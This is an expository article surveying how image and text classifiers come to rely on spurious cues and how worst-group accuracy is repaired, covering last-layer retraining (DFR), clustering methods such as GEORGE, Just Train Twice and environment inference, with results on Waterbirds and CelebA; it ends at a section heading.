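# Using Internal Features to Anticipate and Repair Reliance on Spurious Cues

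## What a spurious cue is and how a network comes to rely on it

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, for example "waterbird" or "landbird" to a photograph. A neural network learns to do this from labeled examples. The core cue is the property its designers want it to use, which here is the look of the bird itself. Other properties often go with the label in the training data too. If most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, a network can score well by using the background, and it will then label a duck in a meadow as a landbird. The background is a spurious cue, meaning a property that goes with the label in the training data but that the classifier should not use. Names for this problem include shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals). Delzer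 and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the research communities that use these names mostly cite their own members.

Relying on a spurious cue can have serious consequences in medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a thin tube that is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed showed no drain, although 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set did. The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with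 a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It therefore performed worst on patients who had not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis.

Such a gap could also arise because untreated cases are harder to see, so it does not prove that the network relies on the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence by showing that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently on men and women, whose X-rays also differ in how often they show drains. After the data was balanced for the presence of drains, the difference in performance was no longer significant.

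### Labels, attributes and groups

Write y for the label and a for an attribute of the input, such as the presence of a drain, which the dataset may or may not record. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a spurious correlation as a pair (y, a) for which, in the training data,

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

In other words, knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Suppose that one X-ray in ten shows a pneumothorax, but six in ten of those with a drain do. The pair "pneumothorax, drain" then meets the condition. But the collapsed lung itself would also meet it, because a core cue changes the probability of the label too. The formula therefore needs a further condition, that the attribute has no proper bearing on the task, and someone has to judge this from their knowledge of the task. Researchers disagree about who should make that judgement and on what grounds.

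A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the attribute, g = (y, a). Two labels and two backgrounds give four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. When the cue is strong, most examples are in the groups where it agrees with the label.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For spurious cues, the important kind is a change in the shares of the groups, as when a hospital starts to use the pneumothorax network on patients at admission, before anyone has inserted a drain. If each group g makes up a share q(g) of the data in use, the model's accuracy is the sum over groups of q(g) × accuracy(g). A weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest value being averaged, so worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is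 a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the same groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) use the equivalent argument for the loss in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. On Waterbirds, their collection of bird photographs with swapped backgrounds, a conventionally trained network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. The bound holds only for the groups that somebody has listed. As Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a model may come to rely on another cue while its developers are removing the one they know about.

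### Why standard training leaves the cue in place

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, looks for the model f that minimises the average error on the training set:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the prediction for example i is from its label. The attribute a appears nowhere in this expression. Let λ be the share of examples in which cue and label disagree. A classifier that reads nothing but the cue is right on a share 1 − λ of the data and wrong on every example in the remaining groups. With λ at 1% it has an average accuracy of 99% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

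This explanation is incomplete. If the core cue predicts the label perfectly, a network that used it would have an even lower error, so one might expect training to find it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) studies this case and shows that standard training can still produce a classifier that relies on the spurious cue. For linear classifiers, it traces this reliance to two kinds of skew that the cue introduces into the data, one geometric and one statistical. When neither skew was present in these tasks, the classifiers did not rely on the cue.

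For networks that learn their own features, the order of learning seems to matter a lot. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study inputs made of d numbers, each +1 or −1. Under the core rule, the label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither number predicts it alone. The third number is the cue, which equals the label except in a share λ of cases. They prove that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Gradient descent gives little weight to examples that the network already fits with confidence, so once the cue lets it fit nearly all the examples, learning slows and the core rule stays suppressed. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% where cue and label agree and to zero where they disagree, even with roughly enough data to learn the core rule if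 there were no cue.

The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. For a constant λ, there is preliminary evidence of a milder outcome, in which the network eventually learns the core rule but also keeps the cue, holding the two in separate sets of units. Some repair methods only reweight what the network has already learned, so it matters greatly for repair which outcome a real network resembles. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a simplified model of training to derive the condition βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ for the cue's early advantage, where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α reflects how regularly the cue goes with the label. Under this condition, a cue that is weak or often misleads has no early advantage.

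Large networks can also fit counterexamples in the training data while still relying on the cue. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group, including the group on which they later did badly. Delzer and Bender describe the same danger, that a network can fit a few unusual training images individually without changing its general rule.

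An imbalance in the training data is not enough to make a network rely on a spurious cue. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents that could search the web or run code, and added irrelevant tags to the prompts of one type of question. Tags that had accompanied factual questions later raised the rate of needless web searches on mathematics problems by up to 39 percentage points. Tags that suggested code and had accompanied mathematics questions, in the same proportion, had little effect on the use of code for other questions. The paper links this difference to competence, since the agents had learned to search well but had made hardly any progress in mathematics. The experiment compared only two tools, so it is weak evidence for a general rule about competence.

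### Counterexamples, and data that have none

The cues so far have mostly been partial, with λ small but above zero. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits on which networks use gender as a cue for hair colour, Sagawa and colleagues count 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images, or 0.9%. That is still enough for a developer who knows which images they are to give them more weight, or to train on equal numbers from each group. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also notes that a learner can exploit the share of conflicting examples to avoid the cue.

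Data are ambiguous when λ is exactly zero. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognizes the animal and one that recognizes the background both label every training image correctly. Both belong to the set of near-optimal models, which the paper defines as all models whose expected error on the source distribution is at most some small ε. Held-out images from the same source do not help to choose between the two classifiers, because they give almost identical answers on those images too.

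Two of the four groups are empty in this situation, so they have no examples to reweight or to use in computing worst-group accuracy. If standard training still produces an animal classifier, that is because of the architecture or the learning procedure, and the evidence on the order of learning suggests that training will more often produce the simpler of the two possible classifiers. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show whether the label depends on the animal or the background. Labelled examples like this, in which the core and spurious cues disagree, are called disambiguating data.

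The method of Lee and colleagues suggests that few extra labels may be necessary. They train several output layers on the same labels, while also training them to disagree on unlabelled images from the setting in which the classifier will be used. Then they request labels for a few of the images on which the outputs differ most, and keep the output layer that does best. On fully ambiguous training data, this method did better with four such labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. It still depends on unlabelled images in which the cues predict different labels, because disagreement between the outputs is useful only on those images.

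### What it means to look inside a network

A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. The last layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the activations it receives, h. An internal feature is a unit, or more generally a direction in the space of activations, that responds to some property of the input. If v is a direction of length one, the dot product v·h gives the strength of the feature for that input. A spurious feature is one that encodes a spurious cue.

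Imagine a bird classifier whose final activations are just two numbers. One is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird; the other is +1 for water in the background and −1 for land. The last layer computes

score = 1 × bird + 3 × background,

and a positive score means "waterbird". A duck on grass gets 1 − 3 = −2, and the classifier gets it wrong although it has a perfectly good bird feature. Retraining the last layer could change the weights from 1 and 3 to, say, 3 and 0. Ablation leaves the weights alone and sets the background feature to zero, or to its average over the data, which turns the score for the duck into +1. If the network had never formed a bird feature, neither remedy would do any good.

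In a real network, the activation vector h has hundreds or thousands of entries, and features seldom line up with single units. Ablating a direction, given by a unit vector v, replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which removes the component of h along v. If the core feature lies partly along v, ablation removes part of that feature too.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as the background, while the network stays fixed. A successful probe shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. In the toy classifier, a probe could read the background just as easily if the last layer gave the background a weight of zero. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reports a real case in a network that classified pictures of clothing, where a probe could recover an image's colour from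 the activations even when the experimenters had assigned the colours at random. Ablation is the better test of use because researchers change the feature and measure the effect on the output.

Both techniques require someone to name a property or a direction beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces candidates without that. It is a second network, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary:

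h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The dᵢ are directions, usually many more than there are numbers in h, and the fᵢ are their strengths for a given input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, so only a few features describe any one input. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs on which a feature is strong and names it, for example "water in the background". Ablating the feature means setting its fᵢ to zero and passing the rebuilt activations on to the rest of the network.

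The names deserve some caution. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite findings that SAEs with different random starting points can learn different features, and that SAEs yield plausible interpretations even of untrained networks.

### Detecting, forecasting and repairing

Detection means establishing that a particular model uses a particular cue, and a correlation in the data is not enough to show this. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for cues in a standard collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They removed each suspected pattern from the text while keeping the meaning, then measured how the predictions changed. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label, the language model BERT depended on nine and its relative RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. These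 tests used only the models' inputs and outputs, so a method that examines a network's internals has to offer something more, such as finding cues that nobody had thought to test.

Forecasting also requires predicting which inputs the model will fail on, and how badly, before anyone has labelled data from the new setting. Biderman and colleagues think that, in interpretability in general, a claim about a mechanism should predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change that. Someone may know that a classifier uses the background and still not know whether its accuracy on ducks in meadows is 20% or 70%, because that depends on how heavily it weights the core feature relative to the background.

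Repairing a model means changing it so that it no longer depends on the cue. Researchers usually measure success by worst-group accuracy. Some repairs, such as training on balanced groups, can work without examining the model's internal features. Even after the cue has been correctly detected, a repair can fail if another feature still encodes the cue or if removing the cue damages the core feature.

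Methods for all of these tasks differ in the information they receive beyond the training data, and this can matter more than how well the methods are designed. Some get a group label for every training example, or a small labelled set in which the groups are balanced. Others use unlabelled data from the new setting, or rely on a person to inspect features and decide which ones to discard. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods, four of which need group labels. They ran these four once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool that clusters explanations of the model's decisions. The tool worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups were very small. According to Ye and colleagues, most methods described as working without group labels still use a held-out set of group-labelled data to choose between models or to train an estimator of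 the groups. Delzer and Bender found that the choice between models becomes unreliable when the held-out set contains only a few minority examples.

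## Waterbirds: retraining only the last layer of an image classifier

Much of the evidence on what a biased network has learned comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built from two existing image collections. One contains bird photographs labelled with each bird's species and the exact pixels it covers. They classed seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of an ocean, a lake or a forest from the other collection. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Because the images are composites, experimenters can strengthen the correlation between bird and background or remove the background, which would be difficult with hospital X-rays.

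Unlike the training set, the validation set, which researchers use to choose settings, and the test set have half of the birds of each type on each background. Otherwise the rare groups would be too small to measure. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a validation set would normally be as skewed as the training data. The balance matters for repair because several methods take their counterexamples from the validation set. Waterbirds is still a standard benchmark, used for instance in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Some of its labels are wrong, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, so a difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

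In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) report the accuracy of a conventionally trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on each group.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 86.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.9% |
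| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.5% |

These accuracies average 98% when weighted by the number of training images, which hides the failure on waterbirds over land. The worst-group accuracy also varies with the details of training. With the same architecture, Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0%. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues measured 68.8% in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson measured 74.9% in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022).

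### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that such a network already has a usable bird feature but gives the background too much weight. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), therefore retrains only the last layer.

They first train the whole network on the skewed data in the ordinary way, without group labels. For Waterbirds, they start from a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. They then discard the last layer and freeze the rest. The remaining layers form a feature extractor, which turns each image x into a vector h(x) of 2,048 numbers.

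They next build a small balanced set from the validation data, keeping every image from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the other groups. In this set, half of the birds on each background are waterbirds, so a classifier that used only the background would be right half of the time.

Finally, they rescale the features to a common range and fit a new last layer to the balanced set by logistic regression. With y = +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, the new weights w and constant b minimise

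(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·h(xᵢ) + b))) + ρ Σ |wⱼ|.

The first sum is small when the scores have the right sign and lie far from zero. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, known as ℓ1 regularisation, which sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The penalty matters because there are about four times as many features as balanced images. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 87.7% to 92.9%. To choose its strength ρ, they fit on half of the validation data and measure worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit on ten random balanced subsets of the full validation set and average the weights.

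### Accuracy before and after

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. These results roughly match those of the best method that uses a group label for every training image.

The repair reduces accuracy on data that resembles the training set. With the groups weighted by their shares in training, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. When Le and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment, accuracy rose by 20 points on waterbirds over land and fell by four points on landbirds over land. One would expect this from a network that no longer uses a cue that usually helps. Landbirds on water became the worst group, at 91.3%.

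The balanced set for Waterbirds contained only about 500 images, compared with 4,795 in the training set, but roughly 125 of them showed waterbirds on land, about twice as many as in the whole training set. Some of the gain may therefore come from the additional counterexamples rather than from retraining only the last layer. A comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this suspicion. They fine-tuned all the layers of the ImageNet network on the balanced validation images alone. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR in each case.

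They also tried drawing the balanced set from the training data, which allows at most 56 images per group on Waterbirds. Accuracy was still 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA, although CelebA has far more counterexamples. They attribute this to the network having already fitted these images, so that its features for them differ from its features for new images of the same group. When they kept the blond men out of the first stage and used them only to retrain the last layer, accuracy on CelebA rose to 89.0%. A developer with few counterexamples may therefore do better to save them for retraining the last layer than to use them in both stages.

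Even smaller sets may be enough for some repairs. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes a way to edit a network directly and reports that editing with ten cleansed samples substantially reduced a Waterbirds classifier's dependence on the background.

### Is the core cue already in the features?

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a biased network can recognise the birds by showing it images with a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95% correlation between background and label had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without any counterexamples scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored only slightly higher on the grey images, at 94.7%. The networks therefore recognised birds on grey backgrounds about equally well,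 however strongly background and label were correlated in training.

They also found that the score for a composite image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network resembles the earlier toy classifier in this way, and that classifier needed only new weights. Further support came from training with ten times more weight decay, a penalty on large weights throughout the network. This reduced worst-group accuracy to 24.1%, but retraining the last layer still raised it to 88.0%.

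Izmailov and colleagues tested whether training methods designed to avoid spurious cues produce better features than standard training. They gave networks from both kinds of training a new last layer. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was then 91.1% for the conventionally trained network and 90% for one trained with group labels. Across six datasets, including chest X-rays with and without drains, no special training method gained more than one or two points over standard training. *HSFM* (2026) starts from the same idea, that the failure often lies in the decision rule applied to the features.

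However, the Waterbirds results are limited evidence of what a network learns from biased data, because much of the ability to recognise birds came from ImageNet. A new last layer reached 88.7% on a feature extractor that had trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds. A network trained on Waterbirds from scratch reached only 53.9% after the same repair, which Kirichenko and colleagues attribute to the small number of training images. CelebA, which is more than thirty times larger, provides better evidence for their claim. A network trained on it from scratch scored 39.8% in the worst group, and a new last layer raised this to 85.0%.

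The claim is weakest for ambiguous data, in which the cue always matches the label. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this case with images whose top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious cue, and whose bottom half shows a harder picture that determines the label. They again trained the networks from scratch. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A new last layer could still recover the label well if the bottom half showed other digits or items of clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks.

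Even the clothing result may not show that the network had learned about clothing. As a control, the researchers trained a network only to tell 0 from 1, then trained a new last layer to classify the bottom half. It classified the clothing correctly 92.1% of the time, about as well as the network trained on both halves. Features learned from simple digits seem to be general enough to classify clothing. Training on both halves made a clear difference only when the bottom half also showed digits, where accuracy was 99% against 92% for the control. When the halves disagreed in 1% or 5% of the training images, the networks trained on both were more accurate than the control in all three versions. A few counterexamples in the original training data seem to help a network learn the core cue, even if it goes on to rely on the other one.

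Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, offer an explanation of why retraining works when there are some counterexamples. They trained small networks on artificial data in which the core and spurious cues were logical functions of separate parts of the input. Some hidden units kept responding to the spurious cue, while the rest gradually learned the core cue. They learned it more slowly when the spurious cue was simpler or more reliable. Retraining the last layer on balanced data mainly reduced the weights on the spurious units. Those units still encoded the cue, but the repaired network used it less.

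### Where a new last layer falls short

This explanation requires the two cues to occupy different units, but Le and colleagues found signs that the cues sometimes share units. They applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions, in which nearly half of the benign cases have a coloured patch on the skin and no malignant case does. To test the missing combination, they pasted patches onto some malignant images. They made activation maps, which mark the parts of an image to which a unit responds. Some units still used by the new last layer responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. No weight on such a unit can keep the lesion and discard the patch. The evidence is a few example images, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that activation maps may be inaccurate.

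The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The original network was about as inaccurate on malignant lesions with a patch (65.0%), so the patch can hardly explain why it missed so many malignant lesions. A more likely reason is that benign images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training. Balancing the groups also balances the labels, which alone could have produced much of the improvement.

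Retraining the last layer can have only a limited effect, as Kirichenko and colleagues found in experiments on ImageNet photographs. They retrained it on images that combined objects with random backgrounds. On test images of the same kind, the network still named the class of the background 11.2% of the time, down from 14.8%. They also studied images in which the shape of one object conflicts with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified these by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

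Such limits may arise because a network discards useful information before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) addresses this possibility by giving the new classifier features from every layer. After ordinary training, the method joins these features into one vector and fits a linear classifier to balanced data, with a penalty that favours using few features. It then trains a final classifier on only the features with the largest weights.

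Hameed and colleagues' method had higher worst-group accuracy than their own runs of DFR on CelebA (88.6% versus 86.0%) and on a set of skin-lesion images (69.7% versus 67.3%), but lower accuracy on Waterbirds (90.9% versus 92.8%). These results are only weak evidence that the last layer lacks something important. The gain on skin lesions is no larger than the variation between runs, and the CelebA result is almost the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with the last layer alone. Most of the selected features also came from the later layers. Hameed and colleagues did not directly measure whether any particular attribute is lost as an image passes through the network.

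Better feature extractors made a larger difference on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues found that the network's architecture and earlier training strongly affected how well a new last layer could recover the core cue. With ConvNeXt, a more recent image network, standard training followed by DFR reached 97% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA. On satellite images from different parts of the world, the same procedure reached only 50%, but this was still better than any earlier published result.

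### The need for counterexamples

DFR uses disambiguating data: in half of its balanced set, the bird and the background point to different labels. To assemble such a set, someone has to know which group each image belongs to. The method can repair a network with a few hundred labelled images, but only if they include counterexamples.

Earlier studies had found that last-layer retraining improved results even when the held-out data seemed to have the same imbalance as the training data. Hill and colleagues first tested whether the way features cluster together during training could explain this, but their experiments did not support that explanation. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, both in the original training set and in the set used for retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining the last layer clearly beat standard training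 only when the retraining data was better balanced. The earlier improvement on Waterbirds occurred because the held-out images came from the validation set, which Sagawa and colleagues had deliberately balanced.

Hill and colleagues explain the success of a variant called automatic feature reweighting in a similar way. This variant retrains the last layer without group labels, on data as skewed as the training set. It weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label and γ is a positive constant. If the network relies on the background, p is low for a duck in a meadow, so the duck gets a large weight. This brings the groups closer to balance, but it can only give weight to counterexamples that are in the data.

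Kirichenko and colleagues also tested how much a few counterexamples help when the original training data had none. They removed both minority groups from Waterbirds before the first stage, and the resulting network had a worst-group accuracy of 31.9%. Retraining its last layer on at most 56 images from each group raised this to 89.9%, though they also used the group-labelled validation set to choose the settings. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 83.0% on the same kind of training data with a method that uses knowledge of the broader class to which the labels belong. DFR lacks this extra information, so if the retraining images also contained no counterexamples, the logistic regression could again rely on the background.

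## Finding hidden groups by clustering a network's representations

Deep Feature Reweighting works only if someone already knows the cue. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that in practice people may not know about the spurious correlations in their data. Group labels can be expensive even for a known cue. For example, CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a classifier has to sort into toxic and non-toxic. The cue is the mention of a demographic group, so annotators have to record every identity that each comment mentions.

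Several methods try to find the counterexamples in a training set without group labels by examining a network that already relies on the cue. They cluster its activations, look at its mistakes, or search for the split of the data that makes the relationship between its features and the label differ most from one part to the other.

### Clusters within each class

If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water had the same distribution of activations just before the last layer, the network would be equally accurate on both. A large gap in accuracy therefore implies that their activations are at least partly separate. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) bases its method, GEORGE, on this argument.

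GEORGE first trains a network in the ordinary way and records its activations for every training image. It compresses the activation vectors to fewer dimensions and clusters each class separately. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small clusters, which are the most likely to be groups on which the network does poorly. GEORGE therefore splits the data more finely than seems necessary and keeps the small clusters this reveals, except those that look like artefacts. It chooses the number of clusters automatically, using a score for how well separated they are.

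Finally, they train a new network with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. It minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

max over g of (1/n(g)) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum covers the n(g) training examples in group g. GEORGE uses its clusters as the groups.

The clusters captured most of the minority examples but mixed them with many others. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster held at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, though these birds made up as little as 19% of that cluster. This was still much better than chance, since they were only 5% of all waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, still far below the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true groups.

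Poor clusters seem to explain most of the shortfall on CelebA. Sohoni and colleagues repeated the clustering with features from BiT, an image network trained on a much larger collection of images. The share of blond men in the best-matching cluster rose from 14% to 93%, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. But on the other datasets, the BiT features gave worse results than the network's own. They leave a way to choose between the two automatically to future work.

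The clusters can also reveal a problem before anyone attempts a repair. The conventionally trained Waterbirds network was 97.3% accurate on average but only 76.8% accurate on its worst cluster. The latter figure is closer to its true worst-group accuracy, though still too high.

On skin-lesion photographs, clustering found a kind of lesion that the network classified less well, but retraining on the clusters barely helped. The network had an AUC of 0.957 overall and 0.922 on images without a coloured patch. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also separated a cluster of benign lesions, at least 77% of which had needed a biopsy to diagnose. On lesions of that kind, the AUC was 0.875. It was 0.876 after retraining on the clusters, and group DRO with true labels did no better. These lesions may simply be harder to classify, in which case giving them more weight would not help.

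Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use a simpler rule for dividing each class. They compute the mean activation vector C of every class. For an example x with label y, they then calculate

d(x) = ‖x − C(y)‖² − ‖x − C(q)‖²,

where q is the other class whose mean lies nearest to x. A positive value means that the example is closer to another class than to its own, and the method assigns it to the minority.

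Their simplified model of the data shows when this should work. In it, the core feature is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, the background feature is +B or −B, and the two agree in sign with probability ρ. The class means are then ±((2ρ − 1)B, 1). For a waterbird on land, at (−B, 1), the formula gives d = 4((2ρ − 1)B² − 1), which is positive only if (2ρ − 1)B² > 1. B must therefore exceed about 1.05 if the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, and about 2.2 if it agrees 60% of the time. The rule works only if the spurious cue is stronger in the features than the core cue, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for weaker cues.

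After dividing a class in two, they average the means of the two parts with equal weight, which should cancel the effect of the background. They learn a rescaling of each feature that moves the examples towards this neutral mean, then fit a new last layer to equal numbers of examples from the inferred majority and minority. Worst-group accuracy reached 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 74.0% when they learned the rescaling from random groups, so the inferred groups contribute to the result.

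Even so, the Waterbirds figure probably overstates how well the method would work with skewed data alone, because Li and colleagues learn the rescaling from the balanced validation set.

### Mistakes as a sign of a hidden group

In Just Train Twice (JTT), Liu and colleagues treat a biased network's mistakes as likely counterexamples. They train a first network for a limited time and collect the training examples that it gets wrong in an error set E. They then train a second network in which each of these examples counts c times:

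c Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) for i in E + Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) for i outside E.

Training of the first network has to stop early because a large network eventually fits the counterexamples too, which would leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the training data worked well. Shorter or longer training gave a less informative error set.

The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. Liu and colleagues' figures for each group imply that the set held about 260 images. Roughly 50 were waterbirds on land and roughly 70 were landbirds on water, but more than half were waterbirds on water, where the cue agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the network misclassified many of these because waterbirds are less than a quarter of the training data.

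These apparent false alarms helped, since worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the full error set and 80.7% without the waterbirds on water. Replacing every image in the full set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only slightly, to 86.0%. JTT seems to work mainly by changing the balance of groups and labels, so it does not have to identify each counterexample correctly.

Recovery was poorer on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words often accompany contradictions. The worst group made up only 2.2% of the error set, about twice its share of the training data. Accuracy on that group rose from 67.9% to 72.6%.

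JTT needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used a group-labelled validation set to decide when to stop training the first network and how much weight to give its mistakes. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The validation set can be small, but someone still has to know which cue to label. With 119 labelled images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9%, but with half as many it was only 76.0%.

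### Searching for the most revealing split

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from the principle of invariance. It requires a feature to have the same relation to the label in every environment, meaning every part of the data that comes from different conditions. For a network's features Φ(x) and two environments e₁ and e₂, this means

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂] for every value h.

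If the environments are known, a training method can look for features that satisfy this equation. Creager and colleagues instead start by fixing a reference network and searching for the two environments that violate the equation most. They adjust each training example's probability of belonging to each environment so that a measure of the violation increases. They then train a new network on the inferred environments, either for invariance or with group DRO.

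Suppose the data contains 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds, with 90 of each on the matching background, and the reference network encodes only the background. It encodes 100 images as "water", and 90 of them show waterbirds. A random split would keep this share at about 90% in both environments. Suppose instead that the first environment contains the 180 images in which bird and background match, and the second contains the other 20. Among the images encoded as "water", all 90 in the first environment show waterbirds and none of the 10 in the second do, which is the largest difference any split could produce. The environments and labels together identify all four groups. For example, a waterbird in the second environment must be on land.

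A useless split does equally well on this measure. If all waterbirds go into one environment and all landbirds into the other, the shares among the "water" images are again 100% and zero, but the split gives no information about the background. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that several solutions tie for best, so the result depends on which one the search finds.

The search fails if the reference network encodes only the bird. Every image encoded as "waterbird" then has that label, so the share is 100% under any split and the search finds no violation. Mislabelled images can cause a worse failure. If ten birds of each kind have the wrong label, the search can put the correctly labelled images in one environment and the mislabelled ones in the other. The relation between bird and label then reverses between the environments, and training for invariance would discourage the new network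 from using the bird.

Creager and colleagues found a similar dependence on the reference network in experiments with coloured digits, where shape was the core cue and colour the spurious one. When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape, so standard training relied on colour and the method worked well. When fewer than 10% were wrong, standard training learned the shape and the method failed. The method worked at every level of label noise when they supplied a reference model programmed to use only colour.

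The search can work even when the reference network is only partly biased. On Waterbirds, it put most examples from the two minority groups in the same environment. Group DRO on the inferred environments then raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% using the true groups. Reference networks that had not finished training worked better, perhaps because networks learn simple features such as background colour early. *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* proposes retraining the reference network on the larger inferred environment to make it more biased, then searching again. The cue should agree with the label more often in that environment if the first search was at all successful.

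### Choosing the settings without group labels

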